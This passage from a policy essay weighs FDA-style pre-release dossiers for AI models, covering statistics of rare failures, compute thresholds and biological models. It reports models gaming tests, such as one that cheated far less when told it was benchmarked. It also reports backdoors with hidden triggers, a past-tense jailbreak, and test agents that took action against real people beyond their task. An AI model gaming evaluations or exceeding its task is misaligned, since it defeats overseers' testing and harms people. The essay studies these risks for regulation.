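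The FDA partly addresses changes made after review by letting medical device companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining, and the results that the changed device must achieve. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, retraining a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment.

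A dossier could include such a plan. The company behind the invented Heron-90B might test compressed and fine-tuned versions and state that none may complete more than 65 of the 100 hacking tasks. It would need a new dossier before publishing a version that exceeded this limit or had a kind of change it had never tested. But the FDA's plan binds the company that makes the changes, and most changes to open-weight models are made by outsiders who haven't agreed to any plan.

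If the original dossier covers the model without its safeguards, a derivative that only removes them creates no risk that the reviewer has not already considered. But training the model on a large private collection of working attacks creates new risk by adding dangerous ability. Requiring a filing only for derivatives with added dangerous ability would spare nearly all hobbyists and track the danger more closely than the EU's rule on modifiers, which depends on how much computation they use. It would still be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts.

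New tools are a harder case, because their makers may support dozens of models without changing the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a five-level scale of autonomy, ranging from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or start other agents. A rule based on this scale could require the developer of a hosted model to file again before adding tools that raise the model's level.

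Other people will build better tools for an open-weight model after its release, so the dossier needs a margin for the capability those tools will add. The developer could estimate this margin from older models. If a model from last year completed 40 hacking tasks with the tools of its time and completes 52 with today's, a margin of about 12 tasks would be a reasonable start.

### Who would have to file?

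The few companies that train leading models are well known, but the people who handle a model afterwards are much harder to identify. In medicine, doctors decide which patients get a drug and insurers pay only for recognised products, which makes it hard for unlicensed sellers to do business. Carpenter and Ezell found that similar institutions for AI were still at an early stage.

An open-weight model may pass through several fine-tuners, a compressor and a hosting company in different countries before anyone uses it. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could add a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until the input contains a secret trigger. Each additional party makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

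The FDA avoids some of this difficulty by dealing with a "sponsor", the company that prepares and submits the dossier, whether or not it discovered the drug. AI law could require one named sponsor for each release, which for a derivative could be the company that sells access to it. Models that hobbyists post for free would have no sponsor, and the only practical place to control them is the site that hosts the files.

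### Harms that nobody tests for

A general-purpose model may summarise recipes for one company and hospital notes for another, and an omission that would do little harm in a recipe could kill a patient. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) concludes that testing a model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on the combination of model and application.

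In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely differed from those of more reliable models.

This argument is strong for everyday harms but weaker for severe misuse, which a dossier mainly concerns. Testers can name a harm such as breaking into a company network, give the model the tools an attacker would use and see how far it gets. The developer could therefore be responsible for testing for severe misuse, while a hospital or its supplier tests how the model handles hospital notes.

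Testers can still name only the harms they think of. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests that regulators used before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers had a similar surprise on a smaller scale when some models that refused a harmful request complied after a user put the same request in the past tense. Testers can easily check for this now, but nobody had listed it as a risk before someone tried it.

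OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and pairs them with monitoring and adversarial audits. For an open-weight model, the best way to find other risks is to give outsiders time to explore it without a preset list of what to test, first in private and then while the developer hosts it, before releasing the weights.

Some abilities appear only after release because people find better ways to use the same weights. One way is to let the model do more computing before it answers, which has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. An attacker can afford more computing as it gets cheaper, so a dossier should give scores for several amounts, including more than an attacker could afford today.

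### What a clean record proves

If testers run a model 3,000 times without a failure, and the runs are independent, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. This is because a model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every run, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce a million failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials without a failure, so ruling out more than 1,000 failures in a billion uses at the same confidence would take three million such trials.

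Even a failure this rare can help an attacker who runs a private copy thousands of times. The attacker then has to recognise the dangerous answer among the others, which is easy for a working computer attack and much harder for advice about biology.

Testers can learn more from each trial by estimating how likely a failure was, even when none occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for many prompts and found that the highest probabilities rose predictably as they added prompts. This let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. At that ratio, a forecast for three million uses would take 3,000 prompts, and one for a billion uses would take a million.

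Tests also need varied prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter the estimated chance of a harmful answer. An estimate from one prompt is therefore unreliable, but estimates from many prompts can predict the risk on new ones fairly accurately.

None of this helps if the testers' prompts differ from real ones. Suppose the tests represent 99.9% of real use, and the model fails only in the remaining 0.1%, where it fails half the time. Testers would never see a failure, no matter how many prompts they ran, but there would be 500,000 failures in a billion uses.

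Testing with real conversations is only a partial remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its estimates apply best to the conversations that remained after filtering, which removed, for example, any with attached files. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method becomes imprecise when failures are very rare. Even if none of the 1.3 million conversations had contained a particular failure, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 2,300 failures per billion conversations.

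A developer that has never hosted a model has no user conversations of its own, although the deployment study also tried using public collections instead. Hosting the model before releasing it would provide these conversations, but would not capture careful attackers who avoid monitored services.

### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes the results harder to interpret, although a model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily act on it.

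Some open-weight models can also detect when they are being evaluated. Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier but were now close to American ones.

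A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them tentative.

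Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it does in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. A reviewer therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

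This weakens any claim in a dossier about what a model will do when nobody is attacking it, such as the claim that it won't break into other systems on its own. Claims about worst-case capability are probably less affected, because the testers train the model to succeed at the dangerous task, though the model might still hold back. For both kinds of claim, developers could run each test several times, stating a different purpose each time, and report the full range of results. If the results ranged from 7% to 34%, a reviewer should rely on the 34%.

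### Tests that outsiders cannot see

A drug trial is hard to hide because the company needs the FDA's permission to start, hospitals treat the patients, and outside statisticians often help design the study. But an AI developer can run a test on its own servers overnight and delete the result.

No government watches AI developers nearly as closely as regulators watch banks, where the law requires close oversight. Carpenter and Ezell report that regulators track hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

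An easier remedy is for the developer to keep a complete log of the tests it agreed on with the reviewer. An auditor could inspect the log, and any missing result would count against the release. A dishonest developer could still try the tests in secret beforehand, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the important ones.

### Thresholds that miss capable models

Most AI laws that require a filing use training computation to decide which developers must file. But the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, which is California's threshold. At the slowest of those rates, in just over two years a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which is below the EU's threshold too. At the fastest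 rate, a developer could do so in about seven months.

Developers can also stay below a threshold without waiting. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more computing when the model answers. None of the laws it reviews imposes duties based on the computing used for answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation to the list and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

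Lowering the threshold every year would work for a while, but it would also cover more and more harmless models. *The Closing Window* predicts that the approach will become unworkable if people can eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

The alternatives have their own problems. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that figures on a model's use may reflect its risk better than computation does, but are harder to collect. They would also arrive only after release, which is too late for open weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover general-purpose models that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That would include a capable model however cheaply it was trained. But a model as dangerous as today's best would no longer be covered once it fell more than a year behind, even if defences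 had not improved.

A better rule would keep computation as a first screen, as *Beyond Training* recommends, and add a short standard test of dangerous abilities for smaller models whose developers plan to publish the weights. A smaller model would need a full dossier only if it scored above a fixed level on that test.

### Foreign developers and scarce reviewers

Users can download a foreign model directly, whereas an unapproved foreign drug has to get through customs, a doctor has to prescribe it, and an insurer has to pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider international agreement far more important for AI than for medicines. Bengio and colleagues add that companies may move to countries with weaker rules.

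The history of medicines is somewhat encouraging, because European countries long had weaker drug standards than the United States but moved towards the American ones. But drug companies need permission to sell in each country, while a developer that gives its weights away loses little when a country refuses permission. Governments have more influence over cloud companies, which want to sell access to foreign models in those governments' countries. Requiring a dossier for those sales would give foreign developers a reason to produce one, though it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

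Even for domestic models, a regulator may not have enough reviewers. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many of those studies covered only some of what a full dossier would contain.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and could resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but if British law had required the institute's approval before a release, developers would have had to wait for weeks or go ahead without a review. A country that requires approval needs at least two laboratories able to do the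 tests, so that an accident at one does not stop all testing.

### What better science could mend

Research could greatly reduce several of these problems. Better statistics would narrow the uncertainty about how often rare failures occur, more realistic tests would be harder for models to distinguish from real use, and experiments could show how much new tools usually add to a model's abilities.

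Drug regulation improved in this way over decades. A 1906 law let the US government remove drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and Carpenter and Ezell stress how much the later system depended on progress in pharmacology and statistics. Regulators also learned to use surrogate endpoints, which are early signs used in place of the outcome people care about. For example, a trial can measure whether a tumour shrinks long before it can measure whether patients live longer.

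AI has no surrogate measure that reliably tracks harm. Written biology tests might become one if more trials like Hong and colleagues' showed which scores correlate with success in a laboratory.

Even perfect tests would leave other problems, because people decide what a general-purpose product is for after they get it. The maker of a personal computer cannot list everything its customers will do with it, or show that none of them will commit fraud. Attackers and defenders both use the skill of finding software flaws, so measuring exactly how well a model does this would not settle who should have access to it. A dossier can support the claim that a criminal group with $1 million could not use a model to cause a specified harm, but not the claim that the model is safe for every use. A regulator that demands proof of safety for every use will either never approve anything or accept inadequate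 evidence.

### Would narrower models fit better?

Some AI models have a much narrower purpose. For example, biologists train models on genetic or protein sequences to predict what a sequence does or to design a new one. Such a model can't write a fraudulent email. Its main danger is that it could help someone design a harmful virus or toxin, and specialists can identify that danger in advance and test for it.

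The developer can also do more during training to reduce the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends checking where the training data came from and leaving out sensitive material such as restricted pathogen sequences. It also describes "locking" the weights of genetic models to make standard fine-tuning less effective at restoring restricted abilities involving viruses. Standard fine-tuning is a weak test, though, because safeguards have often withstood the attacks their makers tried but failed against other attacks.

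Such a model meets Carpenter and Ezell's conditions on the product and on measuring harm better than a chatbot does. It does no better on enforcement, because people can still copy and modify the weights. Confirming the danger can also be a problem, since the only sure way to find out whether a designed virus works is to make it. Reviewers would have to rely on predictions or harmless substitutes.

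The limits on use also weaken once someone connects a biological model to a general-purpose one. An agent that can run the biological model, search databases and operate laboratory equipment may let a person use the model without the training this once required. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore calls for safeguards on the whole system as well as on the model. A dossier for a biological model should include tests in which a capable agent operates the model.

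Current rules mostly overlook biological models. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably not count as general-purpose under the European Commission's rule of thumb, because it generates neither language nor images. It may also fall far below the computation thresholds in American state laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data can be dangerous in its own field while scoring poorly on general tests. Lawmakers could require a dossier for biological models based on their data and abilities, whatever their size. Regulators would have fewer of them to review than general-purpose models and their derivatives, and could learn from them how to judge a dossier before taking on harder cases.
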